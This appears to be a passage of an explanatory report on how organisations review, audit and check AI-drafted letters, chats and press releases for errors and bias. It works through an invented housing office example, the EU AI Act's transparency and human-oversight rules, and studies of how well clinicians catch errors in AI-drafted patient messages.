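# Human review, automated bias detection and continuous auditing of AI-written messages

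## AI-drafted messages, the harm they can do and the three safeguards

An AI-drafted message is a text that a large language model writes and an organisation then sends or publishes under its own name. Hospitals use these models to answer patients, companies to answer customers, newsrooms to write news items, and public bodies to write notices and press releases. If a mistake is not corrected before the message goes out, readers can lose money or their home, or miss out on proper treatment. Three safeguards are meant to limit this harm: human review of messages, software that looks for bias and other faults, and repeated audits while the system is in use.

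### How a model produces a reply

A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, then adds one of the likely ones and repeats the calculation. Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating LLM Ethics*, a review of 192 papers, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

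P(u₁, u₂, …, uₜ) = P(u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁) × … × P(uₜ | u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

Each u is a token, and the upright bar means "given". When a tenant writes to a landlord, the tokens before the reply include the organisation's standing instruction (answer politely, use the records below), the tenant's message, and any records a search program has fetched, such as the rent account or a page of policy. The reply is a continuation of all this text.

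No term in the product measures truth. "The plumber will come on Tuesday" and "The plumber will come on Thursday" are equally good English, and if the repair record is missing or out of date, the model has little basis for choosing between them. Fetched records help a great deal because they put the right date among the tokens the reply depends on. But the search can return another tenant's file or last year's policy, and the model can garble a correct record. The wrong sentence then reads as smoothly as the right one, which is why Jiao and colleagues list convincing but false content among the main ethical concerns about these systems.

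*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated (made-up) claims, though this ratio doesn't show how common such claims are. Of 100 articles that a detector had flagged and the researchers then checked by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI.

### How common such texts are

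Press releases have the longest record of AI drafting. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies to estimate how much text language models had written or substantially modified. By September 2024 the share was about 24% on the distribution service Newswire, 16% on its larger rival PR Newswire, and 14% in the press releases of United Nations country teams. The shares on Newswire and PR Newswire had been flat since December 2023. The researchers thought that either all the firms willing to use the tools had already started, or newer models had become harder to detect.

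More recent figures show renewed growth. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that Pangram Labs scanned 178,672 English releases on PR Newswire and found AI-generated text in 22% of those from August 2025 and 48% of those from June 2026. Pangram sells the detector it used. It counts a whole release if the detector finds any AI text in it (the median flagged release was 52% AI-written), whereas Liang and colleagues estimated AI's share of all text. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show that AI use tripled. The doubling within Pangram's own figures is better evidence of growth because both figures came from one company's detector.

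Public bodies appear to lag in using AI to write. After correcting for detector errors, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 29.5% of .com pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against 5.8% of .gov pages. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) studied ten streams of government-related documents from the United States and China. They put the average flagged share of a document in 2026 at 5% for the United States and 7% for China, but the margins of error were wide and only four of the ten streams showed a statistically significant signal.

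All of these numbers describe published text. Outside researchers cannot scan replies to individual patients, tenants and customers because they are in private inboxes, and a detector cannot show whether anyone checked a text before it was sent.

### A housing office and four kinds of harm

In an invented example, a housing office uses a language model to draft 10,000 replies a month to letters about rent, repairs and waiting lists. Of these, 500 contain an error that could harm the recipient. The other 9,500 are sound when read one at a time, and the two groups look alike on the surface.

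Some of the 500 messages contain a false statement. For example, a reply tells a tenant she has 28 days to appeal against a decision when the rule allows 14, so she appeals on day 20 and is too late. Anyone who knows the rule or looks it up can find this error.

A harmful omission is harder to spot than a false statement because every sentence in the message may be true. Suppose a tenant in arrears asks how to pay, and the reply explains the payment plan correctly but leaves out a hardship fund that would have covered the debt and that closes on Friday. A reviewer who compares the reply with the records line by line will find no errors, and has to know what a good answer would have contained to notice that the fund is missing.

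AI-drafted messages can also make promises the sender cannot keep. For example, a reply might tell a family that a plumber will come tomorrow morning when the office has no plumber free for a week. The family then takes a day off work to wait. Whether such a promise is an error depends on the office's staff and powers, and the model may have no record of either.

The last kind of harm is unequal treatment of groups. Two tenants report the same mould in the same building. One gets an inspection, while the other, who has a foreign-sounding name, is advised to open the windows. Either reply could seem reasonable by itself, so unequal treatment can go unnoticed among the 9,500 replies that look sound. Jiao and colleagues trace such differences to biases in the text models learn from. One of the definitions that Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) give for assessing this, in *Data Governance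 for Generative and Agentic AI*, is "individual fairness", which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. It doesn't specify which similarities count, and that is easier to decide for mould reports than for places on a waiting list.

### Expected harm

Harm minimisation, for messages, means lowering expected harm:

expected harm = faulty messages that get through × average harm of each

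With no safeguard, all 500 faulty replies reach tenants. A safeguard's catch rate is the share of faulty messages that it flags or corrects, so with a catch rate of 60%, 200 would still reach tenants. Its false alarm rate is the share of sound messages that it wrongly flags. This rate does not enter the formula directly, but false alarms delay replies to tenants and take up staff time.

The average in the formula covers only the errors that get through, so a catch rate is of little use for judging harm unless it is clear which errors were caught. Suppose that 450 of the 500 errors each cost a tenant £10, say for a wasted trip, and the other 50 each cost £1,000, for a total of £54,500. A safeguard that stops all of the £10 errors and none of the £1,000 errors has a catch rate of 90% but leaves £50,000 of harm. One that stops only the £1,000 errors has a catch rate of 10% and leaves £4,500.

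An organisation can also cut harm without making the model more accurate. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected harm of an automated action as the product of four factors: the probability of failure, the value at risk, the system's authority to change things without a human, and the number of further steps the failure sets off before someone catches it. They offer this as a conceptual model, without measured values, but it suggests measures the housing office might otherwise overlook, such as barring drafts from promising money or dates, or letting the system write about a tenancy but not alter it.

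Pounds are a crude measure of the harm done when someone loses their home. A total also does not show who is harmed, so an office could reduce it while one group of tenants kept getting worse answers than others.

### What each safeguard looks at, and when

In human review, a person who can change or stop a message examines its substance; the law has its own tests for what qualifies. The reviewer checks one message at a time, usually before it is sent and ideally with the incoming letter and the records open. A well-informed reviewer with enough time could find a false deadline, an impossible promise or a failure to mention a hardship fund. But text is hard to review. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts it with the scores or categories that older, narrower systems produce. With those, the reviewer only has to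 decide whether the result makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model produces the kind of finished analysis the reviewer would otherwise have written, in fluent and apparently well-reasoned prose. Checking it properly can mean redoing much of the work.

Automated bias detection uses software for part of the search for faults. Some tools check each draft before it is sent, for instance with a model judge, a language model that grades or flags another model's output. Others compare many outputs to find group bias, a systematic difference in how messages treat people from different groups whose cases are otherwise alike. In a paired test, the housing office would submit the mould complaint twice, changing only the tenant's name, and compare the replies. It can run this test before the system answers any real letters and as often as it likes afterwards. Software can also read all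 10,000 replies, which few offices could ask of their staff, but it can find only the faults someone has designed it to look for.

Continuous auditing examines the whole system. An audit is a documented check against a stated standard, and it is continuous when it repeats automatically, or nearly so, while the system is in use. Audits are repeated because a system's behaviour can change after testing, which is called drift. This can happen when the supplier updates the model, or when the office changes its rent policy but leaves the old page in the files. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes the basic method as working out who could get hurt in one particular use of a system, and then how to monitor for that harm. The housing office might draw a sample of sent replies every week and count misstated appeal deadlines. Because tenants already have those replies,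 the findings mostly protect people who write later, unless the office also corrects the replies it has already sent.

### In, on and over the loop

A human *in* the loop must approve each message before it goes out, while a human *on* the loop watches as messages go out automatically and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference by cause and effect. Every output has to pass through the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. If a caseworker in the loop goes home on Friday with 300 drafts waiting, 300 tenants get no answer until Monday. If the caseworker were on the loop instead, all 300 replies would go out, including any with errors.

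The test settles some cases that look ambiguous. If the system holds each reply for ten minutes so that a caseworker can cancel it, the caseworker is on the loop, even if the screen looks like an approval form. If the office must sign off a day's replies in one batch before any are sent, the signatory is in the loop, even if they sign purely out of habit. This is because Baum and Laux are describing the structure of the process and treat the quality of attention as a separate question. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) addresses that question and argues that a gate someone passes as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

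A human *over* the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its aggregate results, but doesn't check individual messages. At the housing office, this could be the manager who forbids promising repair dates, reads the monthly error figures and rewrites the model's instruction when errors rise. Baum and Laux count both activities as forms of being on the loop, calling periodic review "asynchronous" and the setting of limits "anticipatory". A separate name is still useful because neither activity can catch a particular faulty letter before it goes out. Continuous auditing mostly informs people in this role.

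One organisation can fill several of these positions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and illustrates these steps with a hospital's radiology department. A radiologist spots a wrong output and changes the report, a clinical safety officer reviews patterns across many cases, and a governance committee restricts the AI tool to certain groups of patients.

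At three minutes a reply, reading 10,000 drafts takes the housing office 500 hours a month, roughly the working time of three or four full-time staff. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that organisations can have the promised degree of automation only to the extent that they relax human oversight, and the housing office would face that pressure every month. Cutting the review to thirty seconds a reply would reduce the total to about 83 hours, but reviewers would not have time to open the tenant's file.

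## What counts as human review of a message

People use the term "human review" loosely, so the housing office could apply it even to a thirty-second glance at each draft. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability for language models. They found that authors call for human oversight without specifying who the reviewer is, what evidence the reviewer sees, or whether the reviewer can overrule the system.

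### The steps of a review

Suppose a tenant disputes a decision that she owes £600 in rent. She asks how she can pay in the meantime and mentions that her kitchen tap still leaks. The model drafts a courteous reply stating that she has 28 days to appeal, that she can pay off the arrears at £50 a month, and that a plumber will call on Thursday. But the appeal period is 14 days, nobody has booked a plumber, and the reply leaves out a hardship fund that could clear the debt.

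The draft first has to reach someone who can judge it. A letter that mixes rent and repairs may need two people, or one person who can ring the repairs desk. A short-staffed office might send reviewers only the drafts that software marks as doubtful. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe such a scheme, in which a program scores how far reference documents support the claims in a text and passes low-scoring texts to a person. In their example, the documents support three of four claims, so the text scores 0.75, below the threshold of 0.85, and goes to review. Texts that score above the threshold get no human review. The missing hardship fund would not lower the score, because the program scores only the claims a draft makes.

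The reviewer then opens the tenant's letter, the rent account, the repair log and the current appeals policy. They need the records themselves because a summary by the same model may repeat the draft's mistake. If the search program fetched last year's policy, the draft and the summary could both give the outdated figure of 28 days.

To check the facts, the reviewer splits the reply into separate claims and looks each one up in the records. The policy contradicts "28 days" and the repair log has no visit on Thursday, but the £50 instalments are correct. Omissions need a different method because there is no claim to look up. The reviewer can read the tenant's letter before the draft and note what a good answer would contain. A reviewer who starts with the draft may think only about the topics it covers and not notice that it leaves out the fund.

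Next the reviewer corrects the deadline, deletes the plumber's visit and adds the fund with its closing date. If the model has misread the whole letter, writing a new reply may be quicker than fixing the draft. Rejecting a draft protects the tenant only if somebody then writes a replacement, because otherwise she is left waiting for an answer while the 14 days run out.

The text that goes out should be exactly the text the reviewer approved. An office can easily break this rule, for instance by using a program to translate or simplify approved letters, so that the tenant receives sentences nobody has checked.

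Finally, the office logs the review. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of a European code of practice on AI-generated content would have had organisations record the reviewer and the date of approval whenever they relied on human review to avoid labelling a text. The office cannot tell from those two entries alone whether a check took three minutes or three seconds. A more useful log also keeps the original draft, the version sent and a list of the records the reviewer opened, so that the office can see which of the model's mistakes reviewers are correcting.

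### When reviewed text needs no AI label

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some uses in law enforcement are also exempt.

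The review exception in Article 50(4) lets an organisation publish reviewed AI writing without an AI label. The article doesn't require review, so an organisation can also comply by labelling unreviewed text. One that neither reviews nor labels its AI writing risks a fine. According to the European Commission's Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover.

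Points 130 to 138 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. At a minimum, they must check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance, and exercises it in practice. Either is enough for the exception. Only the definition of editorial control mentions the power to change a text, so a knowledgeable reviewer whose corrections the publisher ignored would still fit the wording for human review, but could not protect anyone from a faulty message.

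The European Commission does not count as human review spell-checking and other purely formal checks, automated review, cursory approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance, or an editorial policy that isn't applied in practice. One of its examples of text that qualifies is an AI-generated public safety warning that a public official approves before it goes out, under the responsibility of the civil protection agency. Presumably the official must also check the facts, since that minimum applies to human review generally. AI-generated articles that a second AI system reviews and edits do not qualify if the human editor only checks the grammar superficially.

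Sign-off also has to come after the last substantive change by an AI system. Suppose an engineer at a water company approves a notice telling residents to boil tap water for three minutes, and an AI program then shortens it for social media and drops the three minutes. The company must either have someone review the short version or label it as AI-generated. Rewording a sentence without altering its meaning is harder to classify. In the same point of the guidelines, the European Commission refers to AI that modifies, supplements or reformulates approved text, which arguably includes such rewording, and then to "any substantive AI intervention", which arguably does not. The simplest way to avoid the problem is for the reviewer to approve the final wording.

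The exception's other requirement is editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The European Commission says the name and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility should be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. Whether that person or body must compensate someone harmed by a faulty text is a separate question.

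This exception can reasonably be defended on the grounds that readers have less need to know how a text was drafted if a competent person has checked it and a named publisher answers for it. The exception also rewards organisations for reviewing. But readers of an unlabelled text cannot tell whether a model wrote it or whether anyone reviewed it. Adding a label takes little effort, while proper review takes hours, so an organisation that wants to avoid both has a motive to call a quick glance a review. A label would not help readers judge accuracy either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes it as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

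### Letters, chats and news articles

Article 50(4) covers only published text, which the European Commission takes to mean text open to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. It doesn't cover private correspondence, even if professional. The housing office's 10,000 monthly replies therefore need no label under this rule, regardless of how well the office reviews them. The rule would cover a notice on the office's website about new rules for the waiting list, because public services are a matter of public interest.

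Letters and chats can still fall under Article 50(1), which requires providers of AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A housing office that built its own reply system could therefore be a provider. The guidelines exclude AI outputs that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" as the recipient's main contact. It is not enough that a human could step in. A tenant whose caseworker checks and sends each reply is corresponding with the caseworker. But if replies go out automatically while the caseworker watches a dashboard, the tenant is probably interacting with an AI system, and the provider must make sure she knows it.

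The European Commission does not define "properly reviewed" in its discussion of Article 50(1). Its definition for published text is the natural one to use, but a provider might argue that a routine reply about office hours needs less review than an article on public health.

The choice of reviewer matters when patients write to their clinic through a portal. Suppose a patient reports dizziness after starting a new blood pressure tablet, and the model drafts advice to drink more water and stand up slowly. The draft has to go to a clinician who can judge the drug and the symptom, with the medication list and recent test results open. Even if every sentence is sound, the clinician may notice that the draft lacks a question about fainting or advice on when to seek urgent care. The AI system is only an aid to a human correspondent if the clinician corrects the reply and sends it, but Article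 50(1) is likely to apply if the portal sends the advice by itself.

A newsroom writes for the public, and an editor can normally stop a text from being published. One of the European Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A sub-editor would check the summary against the article for a wrong vote count or a dropped qualification such as "subject to a court ruling". Even a faithful summary can be wrong, because it will repeat any error in the article. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception. This spares them extra paperwork, but the quality of the review then depends heavily on standards that editors may have written before they used AI.

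In customer service, a chatbot often answers simple questions and passes harder ones to an employee, who may use AI-written suggestions. The European Commission considers employees who use such suggestions to be the ones corresponding with the customer, but expects disclosure for answers that come from the AI system without proper review. To review a reply to a refund request properly, the employee would need to see the order and the refund policy, and would need the authority to grant the refund or have to send the draft to a supervisor. An employee who can correct the wording of a promise but has no say in whether the company keeps it can review only part of the message.

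### The standing of the guidelines and the code

When the guidelines appeared on 20 July 2026, the European Commission had approved only their content. Its covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said that the Commission would adopt them formally once all the language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from then. The web page for the guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. The page was last updated on 5 November and offers 23 language versions, covering every official EU language except Romanian. It gives no separate adoption date, but the translations suggest that formal adoption took place between late July and early November.

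The guidelines are not binding, even once adopted. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, so a court could read "human review" more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does. The obligations in Article 50 have applied since August, regardless of the guidelines' status.

Independent experts drew up the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's accompanying web page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signatories can use the code's measures to show that they comply with the labelling rules, while other organisations have to show that their own methods are adequate. Signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring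 that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to Munch's (2026) summary in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

One definition in the European Commission's code is narrower than the AI Act. It applies the labelling commitments to writing that has had no human review or editorial control and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this leaves out a company that publishes unreviewed AI articles but accepts responsibility for them. The Act requires the company to label those articles, because its exception requires both review and responsibility. The Commission states that the code replaces neither the Act nor the guidelines, so a company would be unwise to rely on the code's narrower definition.

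### Article 14 and high-risk systems

The AI Act also has a general rule on human oversight, Article 14, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the Commission's definition of review, it doesn't describe how a person should examine a particular text, and having a person on the loop might satisfy it in some settings.

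Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the law to 27 July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone systems is now 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The deadline for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, is 2 August 2028.

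Writing letters doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, so Article 14 could apply to a program that decides who qualifies for emergency housing. It probably would not apply to one that only words replies about leaking taps.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's requirement that providers enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It describes responsibility as divided asymmetrically between providers and the organisations using the systems. This could matter in the housing office, where the supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the approval screen, but the office decides whether a caseworker has three minutes or thirty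 seconds for each draft.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They start from the claim that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. A person can do this effectively only if they have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. All four are necessary, so having more of one cannot make up for lacking another.

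At the housing office, causal power means that a caseworker can change or stop a reply and that the system carries out the decision. A caseworker has very little causal power if the reject button sends the draft back to the same queue, where a colleague approves it an hour later. Access to the facts includes the tenant's file, the appeals policy and some understanding of the model. A caseworker who knows that the model sometimes fetches outdated policies will check the policy's date.

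Self-control is the ability to make a considered decision and act on it. A reviewer may know how to check an appeal deadline and still fail to do so at the end of a long shift. The intentions condition concerns what the reviewer is trying to achieve. An office that ranks caseworkers by how many drafts they clear encourages them to aim for an empty queue. A caseworker with that aim may approve a doubtful reply that one trying to protect tenants would stop.

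The Commission's definition of human review partly overlaps with the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Relevant knowledge and fact-checking correspond roughly to access to the facts, and editorial control includes the power to alter or reject a text. The word "deliberate" excludes a purely reflexive click, but the definition sets no limits on workload and contains nothing about incentives. The terms "sufficient" and "suitable" in the account by Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or access a particular message calls for. A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still miss errors, and the number of errors reviewers catch in practice has to be measured.

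A review is substantive if a serious error that the reviewer could reasonably have found would have led them to change or stop the draft, and ceremonial if they would have approved the draft whatever it contained. Nobody can directly observe what a reviewer would have done with a different draft, but the log contains clues.

Five per cent of the housing office's drafts are faulty, so a reviewer who caught every fault would change about one draft in 20. If the faults fall at random, the chance that 100 drafts in a row contain none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who caught 60% of the faults and changed nothing else would change 3% of drafts, and would have a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of approving 100 in a row unchanged. A caseworker who approves 100 consecutive drafts unchanged is therefore more likely to be approving them automatically than to have had a lucky run, unless that caseworker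 handles only simple letters. Frequent changes are weaker evidence that a caseworker is reviewing properly, since a reviewer can alter greetings and commas without opening the case file.

### Four hard cases

When a caseworker approves a reply with one click, the click shows only that a person was involved. It records a real review if the caseworker has just compared the draft with the tenant's file, but if they have read only the first line, it is the cursory approval that the Commission excludes. A second confirmation button would not change that. Showing the records beside the draft on the approval screen can help, but the caseworker can still ignore them.

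**A second AI as reviewer.** Automated review cannot qualify as human review under the guidelines, even if it finds more errors than a person would. This rule can be defended, though it may seem perverse if the aim is to reduce harm. The exception depends on a person exercising professional judgement, and a second model may also share the first one's mistakes, for example if both rely on the same outdated policy.

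Review is harder to classify when a person works from the results of a second system that checks the draft. The system might list each claim next to the passage that supports it. A caseworker who reads every passage, checks that the policy is current and considers what is missing is examining the substance of the message with the help of a search tool, which appears to meet the definition of human review. If the screen shows only "all claims verified" and the caseworker accepts this, the review is still automated.

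**Checking a sample after sending.** Suppose the housing office reads 200 of its 10,000 replies at the end of each month. If about 500 of the 10,000 are faulty, the sample will contain about ten of them on average. Even if the reviewers find all ten and write to those tenants, about 490 faulty replies remain undetected. The reviewers also haven't stopped any faulty reply before it arrived, so this is a useful audit but not review of the messages. The same holds in law for published text. The AI label is due by the time a reader first sees the text, so a review a month later comes too late to justify leaving it off. Reading a sample before release is better, but it counts as review only for the messages in the sample.

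A housing lawyer without access to the office's records reviews the reply to the tenant who disputes her arrears. The lawyer knows that the appeal period is 14 days and corrects it from memory, but cannot tell whether a plumber is coming on Thursday or whether the office has agreed to £50 instalments. Because the lawyer cannot complete the minimum fact-check, the review falls short despite their legal knowledge. The same lawyer could properly review a general notice about appeal rights using only the current regulations, because it contains no facts about individual tenants.

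A temporary clerk with full access to the files, by contrast, can see that the repair log has no visit on Thursday but may not realise that the policy page is out of date. Since the Commission's definition allows "one or more" reviewers, the office could have the clerk and the lawyer check the reply together, as long as each knows which claims the other is relying on them to verify.

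## How many errors reviewers catch and why they miss the rest

The catch rate for faulty drafts and the false alarm rate for sound ones together describe how well a reviewer does. A reviewer can easily improve one by making the other worse. A caseworker who rejected all 10,000 of the month's drafts would catch every error but also reject every sound draft, and the housing office would have to write every letter itself.

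### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human judgement, separates two reasons for a low catch rate. The reviewer may be unable to tell faulty drafts from sound ones, or may have doubts and let the draft through anyway. The theory treats every draft as arousing some amount of suspicion. Faulty drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two numbers describe the reviewer:

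d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A reviewer's ability to tell the groups apart is d′, which is zero for someone who flags drafts at random. Reluctance to object is c, which rises as the reviewer demands more suspicion before stopping a draft. Three invented caseworkers, each reviewing the same 10,000 drafts, show the difference:

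| Caseworker | Faulty drafts stopped (of 500) | Sound drafts stopped (of 9,500) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 167 | 190 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Beth | 317 | 950 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| Carla | 242 | 70 | 2.40 | 1.24 |

Amir and Beth are equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, but Beth objects more readily. She stops 150 more faulty drafts than Amir and holds up 760 more sound ones. Carla is as reluctant to object as Amir, but she is better at telling the drafts apart, perhaps because she keeps the repair log open. She stops more faulty drafts than he does and holds up fewer sound ones. If the office tells Amir to be more suspicious, his results will become more like Beth's. The office will have to give him better records, more training or more time if it wants him to match Carla.

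How readily a reviewer should object to a draft depends on what mistakes cost. In the earlier example, the 500 errors cost tenants £54,500, or £109 each on average. Suppose a second look at a draft costs the office £10 if the draft is sound, and always finds the error if there is one. If p is the chance that the draft is faulty, stopping it is worthwhile when p × £109 is more than (1 − p) × £10, which is true whenever p exceeds about 8%. At these costs, a reviewer who objects only when a draft seems more likely wrong than right is setting the threshold far too high.

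### What physicians missed in a simulation

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues measured how often physicians caught errors in AI-drafted messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, editing the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* both summarise the study.

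Four of the 18 drafts were faulty. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. Another failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic information about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

On average, the 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four drafts, and the others each sent at least one faulty reply.

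Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, depending on the error, sent the faulty draft unedited. Since about two thirds missed the average error, roughly a quarter must have edited the draft but left the error in. An office that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% that they were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But using mostly sound drafts is safe only if reviewers notice the errors in the others, and most of these physicians failed to notice them.

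The one-third figure is a rough estimate based on 20 doctors and four errors, with no real patient waiting for an answer. Both summaries report the errors that doctors missed but not any needless changes they made to sound drafts. Without those, readers cannot calculate d′ and c to tell whether the doctors were poor at spotting these errors or too ready to let doubtful drafts pass.

### What clinicians did with drafts in live use

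Clinicians left most AI drafts unused in live pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including three US pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. A later project at NYU Langone Health observed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When providers saw a draft, they chose to start from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

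GPT-4 wrote the drafts in the three pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the percentages reflect how clinicians treated an early generation of drafts, and an office shouldn't expect its own staff to match them.

The drafts saved little time. At NYU the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but time spent reading, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the gain. Tai-Seale and colleagues, whose pilot Hu and colleagues include, examined 10,679 replies and found that physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies that adoption in live pilots was low, clinicians edited almost every draft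 they used, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Dartmouth, estimates how much clinicians would edit drafts from newer models. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at a rural US health system. They used most of these to train models and drew their test sets from the remaining 2,000. A model judge estimated the edits, and no clinician edited a draft in the study. For each sentence in a clinician's own reply, the judge looked for matching content in the AI's draft. Sentences without a match counted as expected additions, and leftover material in the draft counted as expected deletions.

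The best commercial system in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain. Its drafts covered 43% of the clinicians' content, but only 20% of what it wrote matched anything the clinicians had written. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. This is still a conjecture because the team has not yet measured editing time.

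### Why discarding a draft is different from catching an error

Clinicians in the pilots rejected four drafts in five, but that doesn't show they were checking carefully, because they reject drafts for many reasons unrelated to errors. The NYU team found that clinicians preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts, that physicians leaned towards neutral text, and that support staff were more receptive to warmth. The researchers also suspected that drafts fitted poorly into the clinicians' routine. A clinician who starts from a blank page may not have read the draft.

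Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and scored each reply as if it were a draft for one of the other two. The average score was 0.24, slightly worse than the best AI system's. By this measure, a clinician would rewrite about three quarters of a competent colleague's reply, so heavy editing is weak evidence that a draft was wrong.

Suppose the housing office's caseworkers discard 80% of drafts because they find them too long. If length is unrelated to accuracy, they discard 400 of the 500 faulty drafts and 7,600 of the 9,500 sound ones. Counting these discards as flags would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 80% each, so d′ would be zero. The 2,000 drafts that the caseworkers keep include 100 faulty ones, the same 5% as before. Whether those 100 reach tenants depends on how well someone checks them, which the discard rate doesn't measure. The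 office also has to write 8,000 letters by hand, with whatever mistakes its staff normally make.

The result could be worse if caseworkers prefer short, confident replies, because a draft that leaves out the hardship fund is shorter than one that explains it.

### Review that removed most errors

Dictated medical notes show that human review can work very well. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that physicians at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned the recordings into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording.

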